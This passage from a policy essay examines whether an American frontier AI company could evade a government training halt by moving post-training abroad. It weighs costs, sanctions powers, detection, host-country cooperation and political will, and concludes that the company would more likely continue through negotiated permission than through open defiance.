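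At the rents used earlier of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the smallest of those RL runs would cost about $20 million to $40 million and the largest about $315 million to $630 million. A frontier company could afford either, but it would have to make large payments to a foreign data centre. IEEPA allows the president to block such payments if the legal conditions are met. Redwood's argument about international banks applies here almost unchanged.

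Running the work abroad might take dozens of engineers instead of thousands of employees, and some could work remotely. But the executives, most of the staff and many of the owners would remain in the United States, where the government could prosecute individuals, fine the company and seize its property. The company Redwood describes leaves to escape this pressure. A company that moves only post-training leaves nearly everything it owns within the government's reach, which is probably the strongest reason to doubt premise 5. US citizens who moved abroad to do the work would also face some legal risk, because American sanctions law generally applies to them wherever they live.

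**Visibility.** A new rental contract in Sweden would attract much less attention than a frontier company's departure. Redwood expects that a highly capable model appearing without a known training run would arouse suspicion. An improved version of a model already in use would be weaker evidence of an undisclosed run, since better tools and longer thinking can also raise its scores. Officials would have to learn about the work from exporters' reports, cloud companies, evaluators inside the developer or employees who objected. The American companies would have to answer the government's questions, and many people would know about a run that used tens of thousands of chips. A small run would be harder to notice, though it would also achieve less.

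The government's legal powers look strong enough to stop a large American developer that openly continued post-training abroad. It is less certain that officials would find out about a small run in time.

### The host country's choices

The host country could also stop the training, and it would have reasons to cooperate with Washington. Its data centres need American-designed chips, and a continuing supply of them is worth much more than one company's RL run. In the month the new rule took effect, Malaysia was preparing to put its data centres on alert about companies the United States had blacklisted, according to a Business Times headline. Redwood also gives examples of American pressure on friendly governments and foreign companies, including threats over chip sales to China and sanctions that pushed European firms to stop dealing with Iran.

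Some governments might welcome the company anyway. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, after the order to Anthropic, some European lawmakers described American control over access to AI as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to secure its own AI. An American developer seeking a place to continue its research would offer them a quick way to get a frontier model on European soil. But the EU's own rules for powerful models would apply if the company wanted to sell the result there. Readers of Redwood's essay disagreed about whether any country is both rich enough to host a frontier company and independent enough to resist American pressure, with suggestions including Canada and Saudi Arabia. Wealth matters less for post-training alone, because the host needs only one suitable data centre rather than a whole industry.

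A host government that wanted to help enforce the halt might lack the legal power. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) reviews the export-control laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and identifies gaps between these and American law. Export controls would not be enough anyway, because the host would need to stop a company from training on chips already inside its borders. If it had no law on AI training, it might have to pass one, which could take longer than an RL run. An international halt would avoid this problem if each member agreed in advance to forbid the same training on its territory.

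Once the developer's weights were in another country, that country's government could also restrict the work, demand access to the model or seize the machines. A company that had defied its own government would be unlikely to get help from American diplomats.

### Whether the government would act

Redwood's evidence of political will is mostly about keeping America's lead in AI. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its 2025 AI Action Plan, and the Biden administration had tried to make companies keep at least half of their computation in the United States. A government that had just halted training would probably have done so because it feared dangerous models. Moving the work to Malaysia would not reduce that fear, and would add the worry that someone might steal the weights there.

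The institution that ordered the halt might not have the power to enforce it abroad. The president and the Commerce Department control exports and sanctions, so a presidential halt would be the easiest to extend abroad. If Congress ordered the halt against the president's wishes, the president might be slow to use either power. California could fine a company under its own law but could not impose export controls or block foreign payments. So Premise 5 is more likely to be true of a state halt than a federal one, although a company facing a state halt might move to Texas instead of abroad.

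A government's attitude can also change quickly. An executive order on 2 June 2026 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter required licences for two of them. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process. BIS has shown less capacity for slower work. It had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, and was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

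The government may also decide to let the work continue. It lifted the restriction on Anthropic after the company promised to look for security risks, cooperate on standards for future models and report malicious activity, but the government reserved the right to reimpose it. A developer under a halt could ask for a similar agreement, perhaps offering to limit its training or admit government inspectors. For a large American company, premise 5 seems more likely to come true through such permission than through open defiance.
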